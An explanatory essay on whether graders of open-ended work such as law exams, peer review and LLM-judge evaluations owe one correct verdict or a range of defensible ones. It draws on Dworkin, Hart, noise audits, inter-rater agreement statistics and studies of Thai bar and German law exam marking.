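# Should graders of open-ended work aim at one correct verdict or accept a range of defensible ones?

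## What graders do when there is no answer key

Grading means giving a verdict on someone else's work, such as a mark, a pass or fail, or a place in a ranking. A multiple-choice test comes with an answer key, a source of correct verdicts that is independent of the grader and reliable enough to check the grader against. In machine learning, this is usually called ground truth. Essays, legal opinions, research papers and the long answers that language models write are open-ended, which means that nobody can list all their acceptable forms in advance, and they usually have no answer key. People grade them anyway, and AI models increasingly do too. People disagree about whether these graders must give the one correct verdict, may give any verdict they can defend, or must search honestly for the best verdict without promising to find it.

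The *Korrekturleitfaden* (2022), the Unirep-Team's guide for people who mark scripts at the Frankfurt law faculty, gives the example of an exam problem in which A agrees to hand in B's lottery ticket without pay. The student must decide whether the two made a contract or A was merely doing B a favour. Suppose that A forgets the ticket, B's numbers are drawn, and the model solution finds a mere favour. One student concludes that there was a contract. She knows the distinction, works through the facts and answers the obvious objection. On the German scale of 0 to 18 points, where 4 is a pass, one examiner might give her 3 because she got the central issue wrong and the rest of her answer depends on it. Another might give her 11 because she argued the issue better than most of the students who reached the expected conclusion.

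The examiners have a model solution, but the Unirep-Team warns correctors that such a solution often contains only one possible approach, and that a well-reasoned answer that takes a different one can in principle still earn a good mark.

The two marks are invented, but gaps of that size do occur. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every correction a different mark"), published in 2024, Hufeld sent real scripts from a beginners' mock exam to 23 correctors, so that each of 15 scripts received 15 or 16 marks. All the correctors had the model solution, and Hufeld asked them to mark as they usually do. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. One script received marks ranging from 4 to 14. Four scripts averaged below the pass mark, yet 27 of their 61 marks were passes.

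### Three questions in one

Asking which of the two examiners is right combines three questions. The first is whether the script has a best mark, meaning one that the applicable standard and the facts of the work support more strongly than any other. The second is whether anyone can tell which mark that is. The third is what the examiner owes the student, given the answers to the first two.

A best mark can exist even when examiners can't identify it. Suppose the exam rules, read in light of their purpose and past practice, determine how far a good argument makes up for an unexpected conclusion, but working this out takes more time and skill than an examiner with two hundred scripts has. If instead the rules don't cover the point, past practice goes both ways and no other consideration favours either mark, then there is no best mark. The two situations look the same to the student, who sees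 two careful examiners give different marks with no way to settle the disagreement. In the first situation, at least one examiner has missed the best mark, and a third reader or another hour's work might reveal the mistake. In the second, a third reader would only add another opinion, because neither examiner has missed anything.

Exam offices assume, perhaps without noticing, that there is one correct mark. In Bavaria's state exam, as Hufeld describes it, a third marker steps in when two marks are three or more points apart. When the gap is smaller, the office takes the average, which is supposed to approximate the true value. Averaging makes good sense if examiners scatter around a true mark, but less sense if they hold two coherent views of what the exam rewards. In the lottery case, the average of 3 and 11 is 7, which neither examiner thinks the student deserves.

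If an answer has a best mark, that mark also depends on the grading standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official scale of the Thai bar exam, which gives an answer 2 to 4 points out of 10 if its reasoning is good but its conclusion differs from the official one. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, explains that German examination law grants candidates an "answer latitude", which means examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. An answer like our student's would therefore get less than half marks in Thailand, however well reasoned, and might do well in Germany, without the examiners in either country making a mistake.

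An examiner's duty is a separate question from whether every script has a best mark. Someone who believes in best marks can still think it unreasonable to blame an examiner who looked carefully for one and missed it. It is also consistent to deny that best marks exist and hold that an examiner wrongs a student by giving the same argument 11 on Monday and 3 on Friday.

### Where graders part ways

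To reach a verdict, a grader reads the work, adopts a standard, applies it, and turns the result into a mark. Graders can disagree at each step, and where they disagree matters a good deal.

Sometimes graders disagree because one of them missed something. For example, a tired examiner might skip the page where the student deals with an objection, and give the essay a 3. Such disagreements are easy to resolve, since the examiner would concede the mistake on a second reading.

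Sometimes graders disagree because the marking standard is ambiguous. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three Bar Council examiners mark the same answer to a question about a company director's authority, and the marks were 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The examiners did not dispute the candidate's conclusion, which was right, but the answer did not cite the section of the code that supplies the decisive exception. The regulation gives a correct answer 0 to 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good", and it has no rule for a missing citation. One examiner put the answer in the lower category and two put it in the upper one. They need a ruling on the regulation, because rereading the answer will not settle which category applies.

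Sometimes graders agree on what the standard means and on every merit and fault in the work, but weigh them differently. The Unirep-Team describe a script that handles several side issues well and a main issue poorly, and note that it may earn only a bare pass because of how the parts are weighted. If two examiners agree that the side issues deserve 13 points and the main issue 3, they can still give different marks. Weighting the two equally gives 8, while giving the main issue four fifths of the weight gives 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.

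In practice these sources of disagreement mix, and nobody can tell from the marks alone how much each contributed. The grading form can also make graders appear to disagree when they don't. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call these forced choice effects and distinguish them from lapses of attention and real differences of interpretation. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still tick one box, so two raters who share that view can tick different boxes and be recorded as disagreeing.

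### Rubrics, model graders and gold labels

The usual way to deal with an ambiguous standard is to spell out more of it in a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels for marking a piece of work. Some rubrics cover a whole class of tasks, with criteria such as "structure" and "use of authority", while others are written for a single task and list what an answer should contain. A rubric for the lottery case might award three points for distinguishing a contract from a favour, or it might instead award them for finding that there was no contract. Our student earns the points under the first wording but not the second, so much of the dispute can move from how to mark the answer to how to write the rubric.

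A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that grades work, usually by applying a rubric. In the Thai study, each model received the same materials as the human examiners: the question, the grading regulation, the official answer and the candidate's answer. It returned a category, a score and a written justification. Because model graders are cheap and fast, they now mark a great deal of work that no person will ever look at.

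Guerdan and colleagues describe the standard procedure for evaluating a model grader. Evaluators collect several human ratings of each item, merge them into a single "gold label" (typically the majority or the mean), and count how often the model matches it. The procedure assumes that each item has one correct rating and that merging the ratings reveals it.

The term "gold label" suggests more authority than the label has, because it consists of graders' verdicts, whereas an answer key is independent of the graders it checks. The Thai answer discussed earlier, which received marks of 1, 7 and 8, has a mean of 5.3. On the Thai scale that corresponds to "acceptable" reasoning, a category that none of the three examiners chose. The three model graders that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. They look excellent when compared with a mean gold label,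 but it is hard to say what they got right when they are compared with the individual examiners, each of whom had a definite view of the missing citation.

### Measuring agreement

Since there is no answer key, most statistics in this field measure how closely graders agree with one another. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It makes graders look more consistent than they are, because some matches happen by chance.

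Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible. Suppose two examiners each pass half the scripts and agree on 80 percent of them. Passing half at random, they would both pass a quarter of the scripts and both fail another quarter, which makes 50 percent agreement by luck. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Now let each examiner pass 90 percent of the scripts and again agree on 80 percent. Luck alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to about −0.11. The percentage has not moved, but these two match slightly less often than random marking at the same pass rates would. (A weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

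Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and works even when some marks are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement between marks for the same script to the disagreement expected if all the marks were shuffled among the scripts. On a points scale, large gaps count for more than small ones. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means graders differ on the same script more than shuffled marks would.

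The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in marks that comes from differences between the scripts, as opposed to differences between graders and noise. If the variance is 12 and the scripts account for 9 of it, the coefficient is 0.75. Hufeld found coefficients of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.86 in three groups of graders, with very wide margins of error, and cites 0.8 as the level that test designers regard as good.

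Nagl reports a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was .58, and that of the mean of all 17 was .96. Averaging alone accounts for the increase. The standard formula for the reliability of the mean of k graders, each with reliability r, is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 9.86/10.28, or .96, for 17 professors at .58. Averaging cancels the professors' individual quirks but not any bias they share, so the mean grade could be highly reliable and still be biased.

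Graders can agree and still be wrong, mainly because they can share a bias. Research collected by Nagl finds that grades of legal work rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and graders who share such a bias agree more because of it. Nagl also notes that two sets of grades can correlate perfectly even when one is three points too high throughout, which leaves the ranking unchanged but can affect who passes.

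The Thai figures show that graders can agree because they share a reading of the question, whether or not that reading is correct. Over 15 answers, the three examiners had an alpha of .36 and the three model graders .77. On the ten answers to two of the questions, both panels had an alpha of .75. The whole gap came from the five answers to the remaining question, the one with the missing citation, where the alpha was −.34 for the examiners and .68 for the models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested 26 models, and 22 of them scored those five answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. None reproduced the strict examiner's reading. The sample is small (the 95 percent interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −.09 to .71), but the argument does not depend on its size. If the Bar Council had meant a missing section to fail an answer, the strict examiner would be right,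 her two colleagues and nearly all the models would be wrong, and all these statistics would be the same.

Agreement between graders still matters because, when it is low, a candidate's mark depends on who happened to grade the work. That is unfair to the candidate whether or not a best mark exists. Agreement is also some evidence that a mark is correct if the graders work independently and their errors have different causes, but it cannot replace an answer key.

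### The three positions, and where they matter

On the single-verdict view, a grader must give the verdict that the standard and the work support most strongly, and any other verdict is a mistake. On the range view, a grader must give a defensible verdict, one that a competent grader could reach by applying the stated standard with relevant and consistent reasons. On the third view, a grader must search carefully for the best verdict, but doesn't breach that duty if they search carefully and in good faith and still miss it.

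If the single-verdict view is right, at least one of the examiners in the lottery case gave the wrong mark. Under the range view, both marks might stand, or the 3 might be struck out because the examiner who gave it treated a defensible answer as wrong. To apply the third view, we would need to know how the two examiners reached their marks.

Courts face the question when a candidate sues. Nagl explains that German judges check in full whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong but largely leave it to examiners to judge how persuasive an argument was, and that American courts likewise defer to the academic judgment of faculty. Examination offices face the question when they decide what to do with two different marks. In peer review, the verdicts affect publication and careers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.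 In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, and each committee rejected roughly half of what the other had accepted. A repeat in 2021 gave much the same result.

Since 2025, the leading legal benchmarks for AI have shared one design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model checks the answers against it. Some developers of these benchmarks publish only how closely model graders agree with each other. For one set of Brazilian magistrate exams, that agreement was .98 out of 1, but there were no human marks to compare it with.

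Developers also train models to raise such scores, so the grader's verdict shapes the work as well as describing it. Tuning prompts has a similar effect. In an experiment on Swiss law exams that Nagl reports, prompts that researchers optimised against a strict model grader came to fit that grader's particular tendencies, while prompts optimised against a lenient one transferred better to other graders.

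## The case for aiming at a single correct verdict

Suppose the student in the lottery case asks her examiner why she got a 3, and the examiner replies that an 11 would have been fine too. She could reasonably complain that she handed in her answer to find out how good it was, and the examiner has admitted that the mark doesn't tell her. Building on that complaint, people who hold the single-verdict view think the student has a claim to the mark that best fits her answer. They think an examiner who works carefully but gives a different mark may be excused but has not done her duty.

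The arguments for aiming at a single correct verdict come from three largely unrelated sources: legal philosophy, the psychology of judgement, and the everyday needs of people who run AI benchmarks.

### What the parties can claim

Many legal philosophers, most famously H. L. A. Hart, concluded that judges have discretion in hard cases, where statutes and precedents don't plainly settle the outcome. Ronald Dworkin (1972), in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, replied that "discretion" covers three situations. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion because reasonable people can interpret "most experienced" in different ways. A linesman has discretion over offside because nobody can overrule him. A tenant with an option to renew his lease has discretion because the lease doesn't oblige him to decide either way. The first two senses are weak and the third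 is strong, in the terms Dworkin had introduced in *The Model of Rules* (1967).

A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced men has to use his judgement, and two good sergeants might pick different men, but he can still pick the wrong ones. An examiner who must reward "good" reasoning is in the same position. If the student has no appeal, her mark is also final, but neither fact leaves her free to give whichever mark she likes. Dworkin complains that legal philosophers start by using "discretion" to mean the need for judgement and slip, without noticing, into using it to mean the freedom to choose any answer.

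The tenant and the sergeant differ in whether anyone is entitled to a particular decision. In a 1963 article summarised in Reynolds's *Dworkin as Quixote*, Dworkin held that generals and businessmen have discretion because they pursue victory or profit and nobody is entitled to one choice from them rather than another. He held that the judge of a difficult contest has no discretion, because he must make the correct or best decision. Grading and deciding a lawsuit both look much more like judging a contest than like commanding an army. On Dworkin's view, as Murphy describes it in *Liberalism and Judicial Authority* (1982), citizens go to court to learn what their rights are, and those rights, if they exist, lie in the law that judges already have authority to apply. If the judge simply chose, the loser would have lost because of something the judge made up after the event.

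Reynolds objects that this argument succeeds too easily, because it gives "discretion" a meaning that few lawyers ever gave it. Law dictionaries and American courts describe judicial discretion as judgement guided by legal principles, and they expressly exclude whim. The objection matters for grading because examiners who claim some latitude usually claim a similarly limited freedom to choose between marks for reasons that the standard recognises. Showing that an examiner may not mark by personal taste doesn't show that she owes the student one particular mark. The 1972 definition avoids part of this difficulty, since it requires only that a person with strong discretion have no duty to decide one way. On Dworkin's account, a judge passing sentence can have strong discretion and still look for the best sentence all things considered.

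### Hercules

Dworkin invented a judge called Hercules, who has superhuman learning and all the time he needs, to explain what could make one answer to a hard case the right one. Hercules starts with what lawyers agree on, such as valid statutes, decided cases and the rules about which institution may do what. He then asks which principles, with which weights, would best justify all of it.

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, gives two tests for choosing between rival theories, each a set of principles. The first is fit, which roughly means that a theory is better if someone who held it would enact more of the settled law. The second is political morality. If two theories fit equally well, the better one comes closer to capturing the rights people in fact have. On this view, a claim of law is true if the best theory makes a stronger case for it than for its denial.

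Suppose two lawyers disagree about how much weight an old precedent deserves. One thinks courts follow precedent to treat people equally, which matters less the further apart two cases are in time. The other thinks courts follow it to be predictable, so a precedent's age makes no difference. Each looks for features of past decisions that support his view, and a lawyer who found none would have a weak case. If both find some, Dworkin thinks they must also argue about whether there is a duty of equal treatment of the kind the first lawyer has in mind.

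No human judge can do all this, and Dworkin admits that a lifetime would not be long enough even to make a start. But there can be an answer that Hercules would give even if he doesn't exist.

A Hercules who graded exams would read the exam regulations, every past script with its mark, the model solutions and the rulings on appeals, and ask what view of the exam's purpose best justifies them. If examiners had regularly given high marks to well-argued answers that differed from the model solution, "the exam tests legal argument" would fit the record better than "the exam tests knowledge of the expected result". The lottery student's 3 would then be a mistake, even if nobody ever did the reading needed to prove it.

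### Why disagreement does not settle the matter

Dworkin gives the example of a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and hardly any of the legislators thought about the question when they voted. The case may seem to have no right answer.

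Disagreement alone can't show that a question has no right answer. People disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, and nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter. The inference needs what Dworkin calls the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a claim cannot be true unless, once all the hard facts are known, anyone who understands the claim must accept it or be irrational. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about what people do and think. The thesis appeals to someone who already believes that only hard facts can make a claim true, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe that.

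Dworkin tests this idea on a game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield as though he were a real person. Under strict rules, a statement about David is true only if Dickens said it or something that commits him to it, and false only if he said something that rules it out. Under looser rules, a statement is true if it explains David's words and actions better than its denial does. Dickens doesn't say whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth, so under the strict rules the question has no answer. Under the looser rules, the scholars can argue from what David later did and thought, and one explanation may be better even though competent players disagree and no experiment could settle the matter. For Dworkin, whether a legal system works by the strict or the looser rules is a question of fact about that system, and the same must be true of an exam.

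Dworkin also points out that "there is no right answer" is itself an answer. In a hard case, the law may require a decision for the plaintiff, require one for the defendant, or permit either. A judge's uncertainty about which side the law favors is not evidence that it permits either decision. Dworkin thinks the judge must establish that by argument, just as for the other two possibilities. Similarly, an examiner's uncertainty between 3 and 11 is not evidence that both marks are defensible.

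This is probably the most useful step in the argument, and it is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how often the third possibility is the true one.

### From valid contracts to marks out of 18

Dworkin accepts that some questions have no right answer. Nothing in the novel indicates whether David had type-A blood, so even the looser rules leave that open. How often this happens depends on how much the author wrote and on what kind of question the players ask. He thinks law in the United States and Britain is so dense that real ties must be extremely rare. He doesn't expect anyone to refute him by searching the law reports, because in every opinion and dissent the judge argues that one side has the better case.

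Exam rules are usually less detailed than that. The Thai bar exam's scale, which doesn't cover missing citations, is closer to a short story than to a long novel. Hercules could draw on past papers and the purpose of the exam, but Dworkin's case for a single answer is stronger when the rules are more detailed, and many graders work with a page of instructions.

The case for a single correct verdict also depends on the kind of question. Dworkin's main examples have two possible answers, such as whether a contract is valid, and the judge has a duty either way. "Does this script pass?" and "Is this solution defensible?" also have two possible answers, but a mark from 0 to 18 has many. If a statute allows a sentence of three to five years, Dworkin concedes that the judge has no duty to impose the maximum or the minimum, and that nobody has a right to a particular sentence. Choosing between a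 mark of 11 and a mark of 12 seems much like choosing between a sentence of four years and one of four years and a month.

A defender could answer that students, unlike defendants, compete with each other, and that one point can change a ranking. Students so ranked have a strong interest in the exact mark, but that interest doesn't give a grader a reason to choose 11 over 12 if the standard gives none. The right-answer thesis therefore gives more support to a single verdict on whether a script passes than to a single exact mark.

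### Measuring error without knowing the truth

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, offers a different argument in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. They compare measuring it to looking at the back of a shooting target, where the bullseye is hidden. Nobody can tell whether the shots went too far left, but anyone can see how widely they scatter.

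Take two examiners who give the same script 12 and 16, and call its true mark T. Statisticians often measure error by the mean of the squared distances from the truth, which makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones:

((12 − T)² + (16 − T)²) / 2 = (14 − T)² + 4

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which depends on how far the average mark is from the true mark, T. The 4 is the noise, the variance of the marks around their average, and it doesn't depend on T. The mean squared error is 4 if T is 14 and 8 if T is 12, the first examiner's mark, and no value of T brings it below 4. Using absolute errors instead of squared ones gives a similar result, since the two examiners must be off by at least 2 points on average, half the gap between their marks. An exam office can calculate these minimums without knowing what mark the script deserves.

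The formula also shows why offices like to average. If the office gives the script a 14, the squared error is (14 − T)², which is 4 lower than before, whatever T is. For the lottery marks of 3 and 11, the reduction is 16. But the benefit depends partly on squaring the errors. Suppose one of those two marks is right and nobody knows which. The average, 7, is certain to be wrong by 4 points, while picking one at random gives an error of 0 or 8, which is also 4 on average. A student who believes she is entitled to the right mark might prefer the even chance of getting it.

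Less noise does not always mean less error. If T is 12 and the office persuades the first examiner to give 16 as well, the noise disappears but the mean squared error doubles from 8 to 16.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein applied the idea in a "noise audit" at an insurance company. Executives wrote descriptions of realistic cases, and underwriters, who set premiums, independently priced the same cases. Claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, did the same with claims. For each pair of employees, the researchers took the difference between the two figures as a percentage of their average. The executives had expected about 10 percent. The median was 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for adjusters. A difference of 55 percent means, for example, that one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets one of $16,700. Such errors don't cancel out, because a quote that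 is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on the contract.

The audit needed no answer key, and it revealed a problem that the people in charge had badly underestimated. But an insurer has an unusually good reason to believe in T, because a premium can be too high or too low for the risk even if nobody ever learns by how much in a single case. No later event will show that an essay deserved a 14. The same arithmetic applies to exams, but the assumption that a true mark exists needs a separate defence, such as Dworkin's.

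### One score per output

People who evaluate AI systems have a more practical reason to want a single verdict. A benchmark usually ranks models by their average score, so every output needs a score. Suppose model A averages 6.2 out of 10 and model B averages 6.8, and a grader may move any score up or down by a point without making a mistake. A's average could then be anywhere from 5.2 to 7.2 and B's from 5.8 to 7.8, so the benchmark would no longer show which model is better.

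Gold labels make graders comparable in the same way. Suppose two model graders pass or fail 100 answers and disagree on 20 of them. The evaluators can't tell from the disagreements alone which grader to repair. If one grader is wrong according to the labels on 15 of those answers and the other on 5, they know to start with the first, and they can read the 15 to see whether, for example, it penalises short answers. They can also test next year's graders on the same labelled answers.

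People can also correct a label, because it is a definite claim by the evaluators about a particular answer. A lawyer who thinks the evaluators misread a statute can object, and if she is right, they can change the label and rescore every grader. Mistakes are harder to find when any score within a range is accepted, because a score that is too low can pass as acceptable.

These are reasons to think a single score is useful, but not that it is true, since even a bad label allows comparisons if it is fixed. Gold labels are also usually set by majority vote, which fits badly with Dworkin's argument, because Hercules doesn't count votes and a majority of examiners can misread a regulation. Someone who wants labels for Dworkin's reasons should treat the majority rating as only a first guess, then have experts argue over the disputed items and record why they chose each label. Where more than one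 rating is right, even a carefully argued label can mislead anyone who uses it to validate a model grader.

### Arguing as if there were an answer

Critics suspect Dworkin of inferring that legal disputes have a right answer from the fact that lawyers argue as though one side were right and judges write as though they had found out which. People can argue that way even when there is no right answer. In Hart's version of the charge, which Murphy quotes, the theory lets a judge give his own moral and political views "a spurious objectivity".

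Dworkin replies by imagining a philosopher who visits the Copperfield scholars and tells them there are no facts about which reading of David's life fits better. If the philosopher joins their game, he will soon have opinions about Steerforth and reasons for them, and he will have to explain why he drops those opinions when he stops playing. If he insists that no player's reasons are ever better than another's, he is making a claim that makes sense only within the game, where it is usually false. And if the game serves its purpose, it is unclear what the players should do differently after hearing him.

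This is a good answer to someone who rejects all such judgements at once. It is less effective against doubts about one particular practice, because Dworkin assumes that the players of his game often agree and that, when they don't, they can still rank the arguments on both sides by plausibility. Hufeld's correctors may not meet that condition, since their marks were widely scattered. Murphy, who sides with Dworkin against Hart here, rightly notes that divergence doesn't prove subjective preference. But the defender of a single correct mark still needs some evidence that examiners are responding to the same thing.

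### Whose true mark?

The noise formula assumes a single correct mark, T, which the range view disputes. Suppose the exam rules let examiners give the main issue either more or less weight, and that the right mark is 12 under one weighting and 16 under the other. Two examiners who choose different weightings can then give 12 and 16 without either making an error. The variance of their marks is still 4, but it no longer measures error.

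Defenders of the noise argument can also appeal to fairness, which doesn't depend on T. Equally good scripts should get equal marks, and a customer shouldn't pay $7,200 more because of who handled the file. This is a good reason to want less variation. But an exam office could achieve this by choosing one weighting and imposing it on everyone, much as a country chooses which side of the road to drive on, and that choice wouldn't make the resulting verdict on each script the only correct one.

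Defenders of a single verdict have a better reply, which is that graders who accept a range must still compare the gaps between marks. If the range of defensible marks for a script is at most three points wide, two marks five points apart can't both be defensible, wherever the range lies. The lottery marks are eight points apart, so both can be defensible only if the range covers nearly half the scale. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein themselves leave room for a range, since they describe matters of judgement as those on which reasonable people may disagree within limits. On this reading, differences beyond a certain size show that at least one grader is wrong, while smaller ones may be harmless.

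### A duty nobody can enforce

An examiner's duty to give the best mark might seem empty if nobody can tell which mark was best, because nobody could then tell when she had breached it.

Dworkin rejects the assumption that a duty must be plain or provable. A vegetarian who says people have a duty not to kill animals for food knows that most people disagree, but doesn't think this cancels the duty. Lawyers treat judges' duties in the same way. They have disagreed, for example, about whether Parliament can bind its successors. Lawyers who think it can believe judges have no right to recognise a later repeal, while their opponents believe judges must recognise one. Some judges may be unsure which side is right, and therefore what their duty is, but neither side thinks judges are free to choose.

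The duty also affects how an examiner grades before anyone checks the result. An examiner who thinks that any mark from 8 to 14 will do can stop as soon as she has a case for an 8. If she owes the student the best-justified mark, she has a reason to reread the page where the student answers the main objection. A second reading does reveal some breaches of the duty.

The case in which the examiner skipped nothing remains difficult. Dworkin tells an uncertain judge to follow the case that seems strongest to him. A judge can do that and still be wrong, and it is hard to say what more anyone could have asked of him. Dworkin also allows the public to expect consistency from judges, but Murphy replies that consistency reveals a judge's disposition more than it satisfies any outside standard. An examiner who fails every unexpected conclusion, for example, is consistent. The student with the 3 can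 say that her examiner may have missed the best mark, but unless she can show which mark that was, she cannot prove on appeal that the examiner failed in the duty to reach it.

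## The case for accepting a range of defensible verdicts

If the lottery student's examiner owed her only a defensible mark, she can challenge a 3 by showing that it isn't defensible, without having to show which mark was best. But she can't object to a defensible 8 by arguing that she deserved a 9.

People who hold the range view think an examiner can't owe more than this when the standard and the script don't single out one mark. They have to explain how she can be free to choose between marks without choosing arbitrarily, and why the standard and the script would ever leave her a choice.

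### Between whim and rule

Hart addressed the first problem in *Discretion*, an essay he wrote in November 1956 for a discussion group of Harvard law professors. It was first published in 2013. In *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Shaw describes finding it in the files of two of Hart's colleagues and reconstructs its argument.

Hart starts with everyday choices, placing discretion between matters of personal taste and choices with only one sensible option. Someone who picks a martini over a sherry because he likes it better doesn't claim that any principle supports his choice, while someone who needs to sharpen a pencil and finds a knife, three spoons and two forks can only sensibly choose the knife. Hart's example of discretion is a young hostess who wonders whether to put out her best silver knives. They are beautiful, but they are heavy and blunt and might look showy, and one of the guests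 is an old judge with shaky hands. She asks an experienced friend, who recommends the second-best set and explains why.

The hostess has no clearly right choice. She wants a successful party, which is a vague aim, although an ugly table or uncomfortable guests would plainly defeat it. She can't be sure how either choice will turn out, and she has no rule for how much comfort to trade for beauty. Hart thinks we would more naturally call her decision "wise" or "sound" than "right". If someone criticises it, she can justify it, even if the party went badly, by explaining which considerations she weighed, whom she asked and how she tried to reach an impartial compromise. If the party went well, she can also defend her decision by pointing to that success, which Hart calls vindication.

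An examiner who must weigh a good treatment of the side issues against a poor treatment of the main one is in much the same position, except that nothing that happens later will show her mark was right. She can only justify it with reasons, so the range view depends heavily on what counts as a good reason.

Hart is least helpful on this point because, as Shaw notes, he never spells out how the demand for rationality limits a decision. Hart does require an official to identify the relevant values and make an honest attempt to balance them. This rules out an examiner who marks by handwriting, but leaves open whether one who gives the main issue nine tenths of the weight has balanced the values. Hart also thinks that the relevant factors depend on the official's role, so that a judge should consider different things from a commissioner who sets railway rates. He doesn't list these factors, so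 an exam office that wants to use his account would have to write the list itself. Lacey's *The Path Not Taken* (2013) highlights this attention to institutions as almost unique in Hart's work, and argues that he failed to develop it fully.

### When the standard runs out

Hart says rules leave gaps because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't settled what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly excludes cars and buses. But the lawmakers may never have considered how much peace they would give up so that children could drive electric toy cars there.

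A vague word in a rule doesn't always leave the outcome undecided. Dajović points out in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* that Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can settle what its wording leaves open. An exam regulation that rewards "good" reasoning may therefore determine the mark for a particular script if everyone can see what the exam is for.

The Thai bar exam's scale has no rule for a missing citation, which may be a real gap. If it is, no best verdict exists on that point. But an examiner who can't find an answer hasn't shown that the standard has no answer, and Dworkin would tell her to look harder.

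A standard can exclude some verdicts even when it doesn't determine a single correct one. Hart's example is a commission that must set a "reasonable and fair" railway rate. It can't set a rate so high that it exploits the public's need for the service, or so low that nobody would want to run the railway. Between these extremes, the standard gives the commission little guidance, and Hart thinks "reasonable and honest men may differ" about the rate.

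### When merits do not fit one scale

A standard can also cover every feature of the work and still fail to rank it. Lewis Kornhauser takes up the legal version of this problem in *No Best Answer?* (1998), written for a symposium on law and incommensurability. He asks whether the reasons that bear on a case rank the possible decisions well enough for one to be best.

A ranking can have no best item and still rule some items out. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. Suppose three essays compete for a prize. Essay A has the deepest argument, B covers the most ground, and C is worse than A in both respects. If neither A nor B is better and they are not equally good, then no essay is optimal, but A and B are both maximal. A jury can give the prize to A or B without making a mistake,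 but not to C.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things need not be equally good even if neither is better than the other. Suppose the jury compares A and B and finds neither better. Now add one useful citation to A to get A+, which is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But the jury may well think that one citation doesn't settle a contest between depth and breadth. If the jury is right, A and B were not equally good.

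Chang thinks the two essays can still be compared. A version of B that is clearly worse than A could be improved in small steps until it becomes B. Each step would change the essay slightly in one respect, and Chang doubts that such a small change could make two comparable essays incomparable. If she is right, A and B are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such things "on a par".

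The weak point is the jury's reaction to A+. Perhaps A+ is better than B and the jury can't see it, in which case there may be a best essay that the jury has failed to identify. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, treat such cases as vagueness. On their view, "better than" has a blurred boundary, just as "bald" does, and it is indeterminate whether A+ is better than B. More information might reveal a winner if the jury has missed one, but not if Chang or Broome is right.

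If parity exists, single marks can't express it, because they either rank one essay above the other or tie them. If the jury gives A a 12 and B a 13, it reports an order that doesn't exist. If it gives both a 12 and A+ a 13, it implies that the extra citation made A+ better than B. Overlapping ranges, say 11 to 13 for A and 11 to 14 for B, would be less misleading. But parity doesn't justify every disagreement, because many essays are better than others, and a jury that calls A and B "on a par" still has to explain why neither is better.

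### When the evidence allows two conclusions

The last reason for accepting a range comes from permissivism, the view that two people, such as two examiners, can have the same evidence, reach different conclusions and both be rational. Roger White argues against this view in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) and defends the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence makes only one attitude to a claim rational.

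White imagines a juror whose evidence supposedly permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Suppose she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. She would end up with a rational belief either way, so she would seem to have no reason to weigh the evidence. Since that seems absurd, White thinks the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

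Miriam Schoenfield replies in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people weigh evidence by different standards. A juror has reason to trust her own standards to lead her to the truth, and the pill might give her a belief that is unjustified by those standards. She can therefore refuse the pill and still accept that a juror with other standards can rationally reach the opposite verdict. This is a good reply if more than one set of standards is reasonable, which defenders of uniqueness deny.

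Even if permissivism is true, it doesn't follow that there are two correct verdicts. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so when two rational jurors disagree about it, one of them has a false belief. Suppose an exam rewards understanding and a student writes an ambiguous sentence about legal intention. One examiner thinks the student understands the concept, while another thinks the student has memorised a phrase. Both examiners may be reasonable, but at most one is right. Permissivism therefore implies only that careful examiners may be unable to identify the best mark, which is a reason to excuse the one who misses it.

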